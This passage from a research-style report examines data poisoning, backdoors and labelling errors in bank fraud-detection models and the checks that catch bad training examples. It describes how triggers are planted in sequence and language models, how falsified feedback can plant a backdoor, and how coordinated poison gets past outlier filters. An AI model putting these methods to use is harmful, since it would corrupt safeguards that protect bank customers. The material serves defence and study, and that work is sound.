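*More Is Never Less* (2026), a study of malware detectors, compares a setting where the attacker's altered samples never enter retraining with one where they do. A similar comparison on the bank's payments, which is missing here, would show how much of the theft depended on poisoning.

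Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between retraining weekly and retraining every two weeks. The main exception was an attacker with full knowledge targeting the neural network, who stole between €728,843 and €913,697 under weekly retraining, almost double the amount under the slower schedule.

Ventura (2022), in *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, found a much larger effect with a stronger attack on fifteen customers of the same bank. An attacker with full knowledge stole 3.8 to 5.7 times as much through domestic payments, depending on the model, when models were retrained weekly instead of every two weeks. Against a random forest, thefts rose from €2.1 million to €8.7 million. These sums are even less realistic than those in the later study, but the comparison between retraining schedules is still useful.

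Ventura's explanation is that frequent retraining lets attackers poison the model faster. But attackers who knew the schedule launched a new round of frauds after each retraining, so a weekly schedule also gave them about twice as many chances to steal.

Ventura's attacker with no knowledge kept to a weekly timetable however often the bank retrained its model, which makes the comparison between retraining schedules fairer. Under the main attack plan, domestic thefts differed by no more than about 16% between the two schedules, and weekly retraining led to smaller losses for six of the eight models. This suggests that the number of attack rounds mattered more than how often the bank retrained. Retraining less often might therefore give a bank little protection, unless it uses the extra time to find missed frauds and correct their labels.

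### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues designed a defence that trains the model on imitations of the attack before it happens. At each retraining, the bank picks real payments at random and changes details such as the recipient's account and the internet connection, but not the amount or time. It then takes the altered payments that its current model mistakes for legitimate ones, labels them "fraud" and trains on them.

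When the attacker had limited knowledge, the defence reduced thefts by 45 to 100% for five of the six models. It worked best with XGBoost, stopping the attack almost completely. When the attacker knew everything, including how the defence worked, thefts fell by 18 to 84% across all six models, but the bank still detected none of the attacks.

The defence helped the active-learning model least. In one limited-knowledge test, the defence increased the amount stolen by 31.89%. The paper's introduction gives this figure as the smallest in a range of reductions up to 95.55%, but the detailed results show an increase. The model contains the same random forest that improved greatly when used alone, so the autoencoder is probably the weak point. An autoencoder learns without labels, and adding artificial frauds to its data may have led it to treat such payments as normal.

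The defence also increased false positives by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the model. For a model that wrongly flags 5,000 of every 100,000 legitimate payments, an 82.72% increase would add about 4,100 false positives. Paladini and colleagues did not compare their defence with lowering the score at which a model raises an alert, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recognising fraud better and how much from flagging more payments.

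Most of the defence's benefit came from blocking the attacker's first attempts. Once a fraud had got through, the defended models were less good at catching the ones that followed, and in some tests thefts grew faster from week to week than they did without the defence. The defence also assumes that the original training data is clean and that the bank knows roughly how the attack works. Two existing defences, outlier detection and a form of training borrowed from image recognition, did not consistently help.

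### Attackers who can change labels

Unlike these attacks, those in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Kovtun, Ermilova and colleagues, 2023) planted a trigger. The targets were models that read a customer's purchase history as a sequence of merchant-type codes. The study used three open datasets, none of which concerned fraud. The models predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to, or whether they were married.

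The trigger was a rare merchant code or a pair of codes at the end of the sequence. In their basic attacks, the researchers added it to 10% of the training sequences and reversed their labels. The backdoors often worked without much loss of ordinary accuracy, but some runs failed, and success depended on the dataset and model type.

A harder-to-detect version of the attack started from a clean model and changed only the numbers that represent two rare codes. Accuracy on ordinary data did not change. When the trigger was present, the models gave the wrong answer for 82 to 86% of customers on the marital-status data and 41 to 76% on the other two datasets. Even models unaffected by the trigger would have been wrong about 36 to 45% of the time, so several of these attacks achieved little.

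The most reliable version added a component to the model that detected the trigger and switched to a second set of answers. These answers were wrong for 95% to nearly 100% of customers whose transaction sequences contained the trigger. Only someone who builds or supplies the model could add this component, but a customer could then activate the backdoor by making purchases that matched the trigger.

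These models may have been easier to backdoor than a good fraud model. Their ordinary accuracy was only 55 to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing, so a trigger had little other evidence to outweigh.

Changing labels can also reduce a fraud model's overall performance. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning cut an insurance-fraud model's recall from 88% to 47% and its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. According to *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, changing 5% of the labels was enough to do this.

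The insurance figures are hard to reconcile, though. Together with the reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, they imply that about 8% of the test claims were fraudulent before the attack and about 20% after it. Either the test set changed or at least one figure is wrong.

Newer research on backdoors has used tasks closer to text, but not a bank's fraud data. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) studies a model that chooses between listed decisions. It illustrates a backdoor with the decision of whether to send a transaction for fraud review, but its experiments covered customer-support tasks, such as routing requests and rating the severity of a problem. One of its attacks planted the backdoor by falsifying the feedback on whether the model's answers were correct, rather than by training the model directly on wrong answers. A payment company that uses another firm's verdicts for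 reinforcement learning, as Lin and colleagues did, depends on similar feedback.

### What applies to customer messages

The self-labelling loop could also occur in a tool that reads messages, because it depends on how the bank labels unreported cases, not on the kind of data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which examines how to monitor risk models whose labels arrive late, warns that poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone detects it. The labels that would normally reveal the problem are then corrupted too.

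The assumption that victims stay silent is also more realistic for some scams than for stolen accounts. Someone whose account is emptied by malware will probably call the bank within days. Victims of investment scams often take far longer to report them, and in the meantime their friendly messages about the investment could enter the training data labeled as legitimate.

The sums stolen, the detection rates and the number of planted payments do not apply to models trained on text. Paladini's attacker controlled little beyond the amount, timing and number of payments, while the bank calculated most of the model's inputs from the customer's history. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) explains that such inputs limit what an attacker can do. A scammer who writes to a bank controls every word of the message, which could make a text model easier to fool. But an attacker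 can make a payment look safer by lowering the amount, and there is no equally simple way to adjust a message. Kovtun's merchant codes are more like text, since a language model also processes text as a sequence of coded units.

Training a model on its own verdicts sometimes works well. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that it did for a detector of prompts designed to defeat a chatbot's safety rules, provided the detector started with enough data and retrained often.

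*SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model tool that the online retailer JD.com uses to investigate suspicious cases, which trains on conclusions that experts have reviewed. In a 90-day evaluation, updates twice restored the tool's performance after fraudsters changed tactics, so a company that stopped updating for fear of poisoning would lose this benefit.

Experts accepted 82% of the tool's analyses, and the number of investigations completed each day rose almost fivefold. Reviewers working at that pace could approve some wrong conclusions, which would then become training examples. They also see only the cases that reach them, so they cannot correct the labels of frauds that nobody flagged or reported.

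## How does training data go wrong without an attacker?

Many of the wrong examples in a bank's training data come from ordinary mistakes and delays. Customers forget payments they made, victims report scams late, investigators make mistakes, and software copies text into the wrong places. Some of these errors make a fraud tool slightly less accurate, while others leave it unable to catch one kind of fraud, much as an attack would.

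### Late, missing and disputed labels

If a bank uses customer disputes as fraud labels, legitimate payments can enter the training data as fraud. For example, a customer may dispute a gym payment because she doesn't recognize the company name on her card statement. A fraudulent payment can also be labeled legitimate if the charge is small and the cardholder overlooks it. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) lists both errors as weaknesses of labels based on chargebacks.

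Fraud that is reported late, as investment scams can be, stays labelled "legitimate" until the report arrives. Waiting longer before training lets more reports arrive but also skews the data. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) explains that many frauds come to light quickly, whereas a bank treats most genuine payments as confirmed only after a fixed period. A bank that trains only on confirmed labels therefore has too much fraud in its newest data. If it instead labels all unconfirmed payments "legitimate", it mislabels fraud that nobody has reported yet.

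Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, used eBay payments and counted chargebacks that had arrived by 1 September 2026. The training payments were made in February, at least six months before that cutoff. The newest test payments were made at the end of July, only one month before it, so some fraud among them was probably still unreported.

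As with refused orders, a bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, for instance if the customer gives up after the bank stops a payment to a new payee. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes the same problem with blocked account openings. In Qu and colleagues' eBay data, 2.06 million approved payments had labels and 3.91 million blocked payments did not.

They trained on the blocked payments anyway, using the scores from eBay's newest fraud model as evidence of whether each payment would have been fraudulent. For the same share of fraud caught, precision weighted by money was 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points higher than for a model trained only on approved payments. But precision can only be measured on payments with known outcomes, so the test doesn't show whether the newest model was right about the blocked ones.

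Labels can be missing for most of a fraud. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes an incident in which they were only about 10% complete. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that old labels alone cannot reveal the current error rate of automatic decisions. The proof imagines two banks with identical records up to today. Every payment approved automatically today is legitimate at one bank and fraudulent at the other, but the records cannot distinguish them because today's labels have not arrived. Each bank therefore has to assume something about how fast fraud changes, and Deng combines such an assumption with checks on randomly chosen cases.

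### How often people get labels wrong

Investigators can disagree about whether a case is fraud even when they have all the facts. If a customer paid for a sofa and received a broken one, one investigator may call it a scam and another may call it a dispute with the shop. No bank appears to have published the error rate of its fraud labels, so the closest available figures come from email and customer-service messages.

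People asked to classify emails get 3 to 7% wrong, according to Cormack and Kołcz (2009) in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*. They compared volunteers' labels for about 80,000 emails with carefully checked labels. About 7% of the volunteers' labels were wrong, and two volunteers disagreed on 10% of the messages. Trained investigators might do better than volunteers judging strangers' email, but fraud cases are often harder to judge than spam.

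Wrong labels also distort the test results of a finished model. Cormack and Kołcz calculate that if 6% of test labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will appear to have an error rate between 5.5% and 6.5%. A filter with twice the true error rate could appear to have a rate between 5% and 7%, so the worse filter might look better.

In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) examined a public set of 10,003 customer-service messages about banking, each labelled with one of 77 purposes. Their automated checks flagged 1,428 messages, or 14%, as possibly mislabelled. Some were near-identical questions with different labels. For example, one message asking how long a new card takes to arrive was labelled "card_arrival", while another was labelled "card_delivery_estimate".

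The true error rate is probably lower than 14%. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people review labels that one of the same methods had flagged in other datasets, and only 51% of those labels were wrong. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets.

Removing the flagged messages raised the F1 score of Ying and Thomas's classifier from 0.878 to 0.920. However, they trained and tested the classifier on the same version of the dataset each time, so removing the messages also made the test easier. The improvement from cleaner training data alone may be smaller.

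Email studies also support the earlier finding that people's mistakes follow patterns. Kołcz and Cormack (2009) found that labelling errors depend on an email's content, with many more errors in some kinds of message than in others. An earlier study that Cormack and Kołcz cite found that natural labelling errors harmed spam filters more than artificial ones. Experiments that flip labels at random may therefore underestimate the damage from a bank's own labelling mistakes.

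### Does cleaning the labels help? The Cash App study

The best evidence from a payment company comes from Cash App, an American payment app. According to its *Trust and Safety*, the models behind its scam warnings learn partly from customers' scam reports and old support cases. The company's *Using Natural Language Processing to Reduce Account Takeovers* describes an experiment on a related problem, fraudsters getting into other people's accounts.

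When Cash App confirms an account takeover, it resets the account details that the intruder may have changed. It also has a record of the payments made while the intruder had access, but some of those may be the customer's own. Customers can report the payments they didn't make and explain in their own words what happened. Many never do, because they didn't notice the payments or can't remember which were theirs.

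Cash App used these explanations to clean its labels. It trained three decision-tree models, each with a different set of fraud examples and the same number of randomly chosen non-fraud examples. For one set, it kept only reports containing phrases such as "hack", "stole" or "unauthorize". For another, it fine-tuned BERT on reports that staff had labelled, then kept those that BERT classed as unauthorised payments.

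The three models then scored the same two weeks of transactions. Cash App took the highest-scored transactions from each model and estimated the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. A perfect model has an area of 1.

| Fraud examples used in training | Number of examples | Change in area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| All reported payments from takeover periods | Full set | Baseline |
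| Reports containing a listed phrase | 30% fewer | +12.3%, among the top-scored transactions only |
| Reports that BERT classed as unauthorised | 30% fewer | +27.9% |

Selecting training data by keyword improved results only in the top 4% of the transactions analysed. Below that, the model trained on uncleaned data did better, perhaps because the keywords had selected too narrow a range of frauds. Selecting with BERT helped throughout. The two cleaned training sets were 86% identical, so the difference in their results came from the other 14%. A keyword search would miss a victim who wrote "I never sent this", and would count as a victim a customer who wrote "I wasn't hacked, I just want a refund".

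Cash App calls its measure a proxy for real performance. It used the accounts it had reset as ground truth, so fraud it never found could not count against any model. The company reported only relative gains, without the underlying scores or a margin of error, so an increase of 27.9% could mean a rise from 0.40 to 0.51 or from 0.10 to 0.13. The study is still useful because it shows a language model improving a fraud model by discarding examples, though it does not show how a language model trained directly on these messages would perform.

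### Duplicates and model-written text

Duplicate records give one labelling decision too much weight. In the earlier example, 21 deposit scams labelled "legitimate" outweighed 20 labelled "fraud". A software fault that exported a single mislabelled scam 21 times could have nearly the same effect. Duplicates can also hide the damage if copies of one message are in both the training data and the test data, because the tool then scores well on messages it was trained on. Removing exact copies doesn't fully solve this, because customers and staff often reuse a template and change only a name or an amount.

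The fraud tool's own text can also enter the training data. Suppose the tool's summary of a case leaves out that the receiving account was nine days old. A busy investigator reads only the summary and closes the case as legitimate. If the bank then trains on both the summary and the investigator's verdict, the next version learns to leave out the account's age and to treat such cases as safe.

A language model may miss labeling errors when it checks its own work. Khan and Misri had a model write messages to fit chosen labels, then label them again without seeing the original labels. They kept only the messages whose two labels matched. A model from another family still disagreed with 3.5% of the labels in the test data. The screening could not remove an error that the first model made both times.

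Wrong text may harm a tool that extracts or summarises facts as much as wrong labels harm one that classifies. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested models on finding the answer to a question in a passage. Replacing 20% of the training answers with unrelated ones lowered Llama-2's F1 score from 86 to 79.

### Label leakage: when the text contains the answer

Label leakage occurs when a model trains on information that reveals the label but won't be available when the model is used. The investigator in Dana's case wrote in a note that the caller had coached her and that there was no tenancy. The bank exported the note with her messages, so the training example contained the investigator's conclusion, which won't exist yet when the next victim writes to the bank.

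Suppose the training data holds 1,000 frauds, 900 of them with an investigator's note, and 20,000 legitimate cases, 500 of them with a note. A model could learn to flag every case that has a note, regardless of what the customer wrote. It would have a recall of 90% and a precision of 64%. Testing would give similar figures, because the test cases come from the same export. On new messages, which have no notes yet, it would flag nothing.

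Leakage also limits how much the model learns from better evidence. In the earlier formula, an example changes the weights in proportion to y − p. Once the words of the note have raised the fraud probability to 0.99, y − p is only 0.01, so the model learns little more from the customer's description of the phone call.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured this effect in text that people had written after a decision. They trained models to predict the outcomes of 33,158 UK employment tribunal claims from summaries of the published judgments. A language model wrote the summaries and was instructed to leave out the outcome, but at least one of two legal experts still found signs of it in 26% of the test claims.

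Their simplest successful model used 5,000 three-word phrases. Another language model picked out 200 of these as likely to reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". Each score below is the model's average performance across wins, losses and other outcomes, where 100 is perfect.

| Phrases available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 revealing ones | 56.1 |
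| All in training, but the 200 removed from the test | 60.9 |
| The 200 removed before training | 61.6 |

With 4% of the phrases, the model came close to its full performance and beat legal experts, who scored about 51 after reading the same summaries. But removing those phrases before training lowered its score by less than a point, so the summaries contained other useful evidence, some of which may have been leakage that the list missed. The list was rough. In a check of 30 phrases, the language model matched one expert 67% of the time and the other 53%.

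A more extreme case is *OncoTraj* (2026), a study of drug resistance in lung cancer, which found that two of its inputs included test results from after the prediction date. Correcting this reduced the model's score from 0.92 to the level of guessing. Leakage can also come from a template. In *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), every Lithuanian court document had a website header that stated the type of case, which the models were supposed to predict. A keyword search got 75% right with the header and 49% without it. A bank's standard "sorry you have been a victim of fraud" reply could leak a label in the same way.

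The basic remedy is to rebuild each training example using only information available at the moment of prediction, as *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends for medical records. For a tool that scores incoming messages, that means the message and the account's history up to then. A tool that summarises cases for investigators can also use notes written before the summary, but not the closing note.

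Filtering by date does not catch everything, because staff often write about a decision before they formally make it, as *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, found this in notes on 1,956 spine operations. Their model predicted which patients would go home the next day. They had excluded later notes, but the model still relied on words such as "discharge" and "dc". They masked those words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its probabilities became more realistic, but it found fewer of the patients who went home the next day.

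Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of this language was legitimate planning. A bank would face the same question with a note such as "refund likely, waiting for manager". The note exists before the case closes, but a tool that repeats the opinion of whoever wrote the note gives the investigator no new evidence.

### Accident or attack?

An error in training data has the same effect whether or not someone intended it. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) treat accidental and deliberate errors alike in their experiments on model size, reported in *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*. They used slanted news articles to represent an organisation that had chosen its data carelessly, and insecure computer code to represent a deliberate attack.

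The pattern of the errors matters more. Random mistakes tend to make a model's decisions less reliable, and more data can partly make up for them. When 20% of the labels were randomly wrong, Khan and Misri's model lost 5.6 percentage points of accuracy with about 1,400 training messages, but only 3.4 points with about 2,800. More data is less likely to help with consistent mistakes, because the new examples repeat them.

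Consistent labelling errors can create a blind spot that works like a backdoor. Suppose a bank launches a payment service that adds a fixed phrase to every transaction note, then retrains its tool after two months, before victims have reported any of the fraud on the new service. The phrase appears only in that service's notes, which are all labelled "legitimate", so the tool may learn to treat it as a sign of safety. Recall on older services stays the same. A fraudster who moves to the new service would benefit from the blind spot without having tampered with the training data.

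Examining the finished model will not usually show whether an attacker or honest mistakes corrupted its training data. Changes after retraining are also weak evidence of an attack, because two of Khan and Misri's models trained on the same clean data disagreed on 9.5% of decisions. A bank can't infer an attack just because the errors all hide fraud, since honest records also label missed fraud as legitimate. A concentration of errors in one type of message doesn't prove much either, because people's honest mistakes are also concentrated.

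The history of the examples is more useful. The clues below follow from how the two kinds of error arise, but no study appears to have tested how reliable they are.

| What to check | Suggests an accident | Suggests an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the messages | Many unrelated customers | A few accounts that share devices, addresses or payees |
| When the errors began | After a change in software or labelling rules | Soon after the accounts opened, or just before a training export |
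| What the examples share | Something the bank added, such as a template | An unusual feature that only the senders could have chosen |
| Who changed the labels | An automatic rule, or staff following one | One person, with no matching evidence in the case files |
| What happened after retraining | No unusual use of the shared feature | New frauds that contain it |

A bank sometimes cannot tell whether a wrong label was accidental or planted. If a fraudster sends scam messages from one account they control to another, and the bank finds no link between the accounts, the record looks like one left by a victim who never complained. The bank can correct the label in either case, but if it wrongly assumes an accident, it may not look for other examples the fraudster planted.

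## Which checks find bad examples before training?

A bank can remove a wrong example without knowing whether anyone planted it. The checks that take the least work use the record of where each example came from, and a data team can run them before reading any text. Later checks compare texts and labels, and those that take the most work require training extra models. Researchers have tested most of the later checks on spam, film reviews, general questions or images, so the detection rates may not carry over to a fraud tool.

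### Provenance, access and caps

A useful provenance record shows which account and device a message came from, which person or rule set the label, what evidence supported the label, and when anyone changed it. The data team can then leave out labels that nobody investigated, or remove every example from an account that later turns out to be fraudulent. The bank has to collect this information when a case closes, because it is hard to reconstruct later. Provenance does not expose an authorised person who lies, such as an investigator who deliberately closes a fraud as legitimate, because the record is still valid.

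Access control limits the damage an insider can do. A bank can let investigators label cases but not edit the exported dataset, and let the data team read labels but not change them. If the bank also logs every change, it can review the labels of anyone who comes under suspicion.

Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or IP addresses supply a large part of the training data. A company can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give each further example from the same user less weight. In the earlier example, a fraudster sends 25 messages from each of ten accounts. A cap of five per account cuts the 250 planted messages to 50. If each account's second message instead counts as a half, its third as a third and so on, its 25 messages count as about 3.8, and all ten accounts together count as about 38.

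Bursztein gives no figures for how well caps worked at Gmail. An attacker can get round them by using more accounts, and Bursztein blames such limits for the criminal markets that sell accounts and internet addresses. A bank can make extra accounts more expensive to use by counting those that share a device, address or payee as one customer. But an honest customer, such as a letting agent, may send thousands of genuine payment notes. If a cap lets the tool train on only five of them, it could raise more false alarms about the rest.

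Labellers need a different limit, because in a small team one investigator may close a third of the cases. The bank could cap how many labels it accepts from one person without a colleague's review.

### Format, duplicates and a second label

Format checks reject text that could not have come through the normal channel, such as a payment reference longer than the field allows. They would stop the very long emails used in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, but not a well-formed message. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could adjust the size of the emails.

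A program can find exact duplicates by calculating a short code from each text and looking for matching codes. It can find near-duplicates by measuring how many short word sequences two texts share. Both checks take little compute, but deleting every match would be a mistake. Scammers reuse scripts, so a hundred similar messages may come from a hundred real victims. The most useful matches are near-identical messages with different labels, since at least one label may be wrong.

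A second investigator can label a sample of cases without seeing the original labels. Gupta and Krishna expect this relabelling to filter out many wrongly labelled examples. It should have little effect on clean-label poisoning, because the second label will agree with the first. The investigator needs the whole case file, since someone who reads only a victim's cheerful message about an investment will probably call it legitimate again.

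A random sample is good for estimating the overall error rate but poor at finding a small attack. If 250 of 200,000 examples are planted, a random sample of 1,000 contains about one of them. If investigators make mistakes as often as the volunteers who classified emails, the sample also contains 30 to 70 honest errors, so the planted example will not stand out. A bank would do better to use part of the sample to check riskier labels, such as those based on a customer's own answer or changed shortly before the export.

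### Training with and without an example

Nelson and colleagues designed a check called Reject On Negative Impact, which measures the harm an example does. It trains a small filter on 20 emails, then trains another on the same 20 plus the email being checked, and compares their mistakes on 50 other emails. It repeats this with five random selections of emails. If the extra email causes significantly more mistakes on average, the check rejects it.

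In a test on 120 ordinary spam emails and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with each version repeated 15 times, the check caught every attack email and rejected none of the ordinary spam. Each attack email caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more good messages on average, while no ordinary spam email caused more than 4.4 additional errors.

The method suits a filter that trains almost instantly. For 200,000 examples, a bank would need a million fine-tuning runs, five for each example, which would take one machine nearly two years at one minute per run. The results would also be hard to interpret, because although one email matters in a training set of 21, one message among 200,000 will probably change a model less than random variation between training runs does. A bank could more practically test a large group of examples at once, such as a purchased dataset, by training with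 and without it.

The check failed against the focused attack because none of the test emails resembled the targeted email, so the damage did not show. A backdoor would probably also pass the check, because the model would give the same answers as before on trusted cases without the trigger.

### Predicting each label from other examples

Label-error detection needs far fewer training runs. The data team divides the examples into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth. After five rounds, every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. If that model gives the recorded label a low probability, a reviewer checks the example, because Northcutt and colleagues found that many flagged labels are correct.

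It is important that the model used to check an example was not trained on it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested a simpler filter, which trains a model on all the data and discards the examples the model fits worst. Planted examples can pass this filter because the model has already learned from them.

Mislabelled messages can also pass the five-part version if there are enough of them. In the earlier example, 21 mislabelled deposit scams outweighed 20 correctly labelled ones. If the messages are divided at random, the model that checks each part has trained on about 17 of the wrong labels and 16 of the right ones. It gives a deposit scam a fraud probability of about 0.49, so a "legitimate" label does not look suspicious. Knowing where the messages came from can help. If the 21 came from linked accounts and the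 team puts all messages from those accounts in the same part, every deposit scam used to train the model that checks that part will have the correct label. The model should then flag all 21.

Gupta and Krishna tested a related defence that changes labels automatically. They divided the training data into 100 slices, trained a model on each slice, and had all 100 models label the whole training set. They then trained a final model on the combined labels. On the Enron spam data, this cut the success rate of a wrong-label backdoor from 99.9% to 11.8%, but accuracy also fell from 99.4% to 96.7%. With only five slices, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. The attack used fewer than 300 planted examples, so each of the 100 slices contained fewer than three on average, too few to mislead most of the models.

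The same problem would affect rare frauds. If a bank has 20 deposit scams, at least 80 of the 100 models would be trained without one. Unless these messages are worded enough like other scams to be recognised, most of the models would classify them as legitimate and override the investigators' correct labels.

### Looking inside the model

A language model converts each message into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before it produces an answer. Messages that the model processes in similar ways have similar representations. Some filters cluster training examples by representation and remove a cluster that looks out of place. Others examine each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's weights.

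Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, measured whether an example pushes the final layer of a model mostly in one direction or in many. They calculated a score

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

where p₁ to p₁₆ are the relative strengths of the push in its 16 main directions, adding up to 1. If one direction accounts for the whole push, H is 0. If all 16 are equally strong, H is 1. Planted examples tended to score higher, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to their having to teach both the normal task and the response to the trigger. The filter removes examples above a threshold that it sets from the gap between the low and high scores.

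The filter was tested on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, using four sets of general questions and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. After filtering, they failed for all 16 combinations of question set and trigger. The table compares three filters on one dataset with a rare-word trigger. The figures in its third column are calculated from the reported recall and F1 scores.

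| Filter | Planted examples found | Flagged examples that were planted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE, which clusters representations | 100% | 35% | 257 seconds |
| GraCeFul, which clusters gradients | 89% | 100% | 194 seconds |
| GradSentry | 100% | 56% | 99 seconds |

GraCeFul missed a tenth of the planted examples, but the backdoor failed anyway. A filter can prevent a backdoor without finding every planted example if too few remain for the model to learn it.

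GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a model of this size, so 200,000 cases would take one to three hours. Reviewing the false alarms would take longer, because GradSentry flagged about 9% of the clean examples in the test shown. At that rate, a bank with 250 planted messages would have to review about 18,000 clean cases to find them. The planted messages would make up only 0.125% of the data, well below the 1% minimum that Zhao and colleagues tested.

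The type of attack may also have helped. Every planted answer ended with the same invitation to click a link, which is odd in an answer to a general question. But a planted message in a fraud tool's training data would be labeled "legitimate", like nearly every other example.

### Removing odd words and rewriting text

ONION, a filter from 2021, looks for triggers that do not fit their surroundings. It uses a language model to measure how surprising a sentence is, and removes words that make it much more surprising. The table shows how ONION performed on the Enron emails in Gupta and Krishna's tests, where both attacks used a rare string as the trigger. The accuracy figures are from the wrong-label attack, and the other attack's figures were within a point of them.

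| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary emails | Success of wrong-label attack | Success of correct-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ONION | 65.8% | 21.5% | 23.1% |
| Translating the training text into French and back | 96.7% | 19.4% | 24.6% |
| Relabelling with 100 models | 96.7% | 11.8% | 11.3% |

ONION stopped most of the attacks but made the spam filter nearly useless. Gupta and Krishna found that only three of the 100 most surprising sentences were poisoned. A bank's messages would be at least as hard to screen, since surnames, reference codes and spelling mistakes are also surprising words. ONION also depends on the trigger being an odd word. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a backdoor triggered by a writing style still succeeded at least 92% of the time after ONION cleaned the text.

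Translation worked better because it replaces the wording of a whole message, so an unnatural trigger often disappears. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) used a language model to rewrite each training example, guided by similar harmless texts that their system finds. Across five attacks on four models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless texts lowered it to 40.2%. In a timed test, the full method made the process 38.5% longer, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes.

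These attacks taught chatbots to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and a rewriting method designed to counter them could damage a fraud tool. Rewriting a real scam to resemble harmless text would remove the pressure to act quickly or the mention of a safe account but keep the label "fraud", so the tool would learn that ordinary wording is suspicious. A bank could tell the rewriting model to preserve the meaning, but scams wrongly labelled "legitimate" would still be mislabelled. Rewriting is therefore useful mainly against triggers that depend on exact words.

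### A method with a proof

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that any attack that works well enough, by its definition, leaves a detectable difference. The test needs two models, one trained on data known to be clean and one on the suspect data. For a given input, it uses each model to find the set of labels that can't be ruled out at a chosen confidence level, and raises an alarm if the two sets have no labels in common.

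At 95% confidence, each model's prediction set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time. If both datasets are clean and independent, both sets contain it at least 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. The two sets should therefore have no label in common for at most 9.75% of inputs. With a successful backdoor, this usually happens when the input contains the trigger. For a scam with the trigger, the clean model's set would contain only "fraud", while the poisoned model's set would contain only "legitimate".

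The proof rests on conditions that a bank would find hard to meet:

- The bank must have enough data that it knows to be clean, and Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how much is enough.
- The clean data must be exchangeable, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. Fraud changes over time, so a model trained on last year's verified cases may disagree with a newer one simply because a new scam has appeared.
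- The attack must be effective, meaning that the poisoned model confidently gives the attacker's label and the clean model does not. The proof does not cover weaker attacks.
- The attacker must alter existing examples. The definition leaves out attacks that add new ones, which is what a fraudster does by writing to a bank. The test might still detect such an attack, but without the same guarantee.

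The experiments used only images. When 0.1% of a set of everyday pictures had a small patch as the trigger, the test missed 2.2% of the patched pictures and wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean ones. When 0.002% had the patch, it missed 48% of them, and the backdoor still worked 69% of the time. On a subtle attack with correct labels, the test missed 9% of the cases, fewer than might be expected, though that attack succeeded in only 35 of 100 trials.

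### Poison that looks ordinary

Most text filters work only if planted examples look different from clean ones, so a fraudster has a strong reason to make them look the same. Koh and colleagues designed attacks to get past five common outlier filters by coordinating the planted examples so that each one looked normal beside the others. Even with the filters running, poisoning 3% of the data raised a simple classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

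The attacker in the study knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, which a bank's customer would not. The filters stopped every older attack tested, because none of those attacks was designed to get past filters. Outlier filters are therefore worth running against careless attackers and random errors, but they are poorly suited to stopping an attacker who plans the examples as a group.

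Newer filters can fail in the same way. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset. Three outlier detectors could each flag 2% of the examples, roughly the true share of poison, and a language model also judged each example's quality. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, although picking 2% at random would have found about two. Draganov and colleagues found that strong filtering and paraphrasing did not reliably stop their attack, even when the filter had a full description of it. However, they usually poisoned the whole dataset, which differs considerably from planting a few messages at a bank.

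Clean-label poisoning of a fraud tool would be even harder to filter by text. The planted messages differ from others in who sent them and how many that person sent, so provenance checks and caps on messages per sender still work.

### When a filter deletes real fraud

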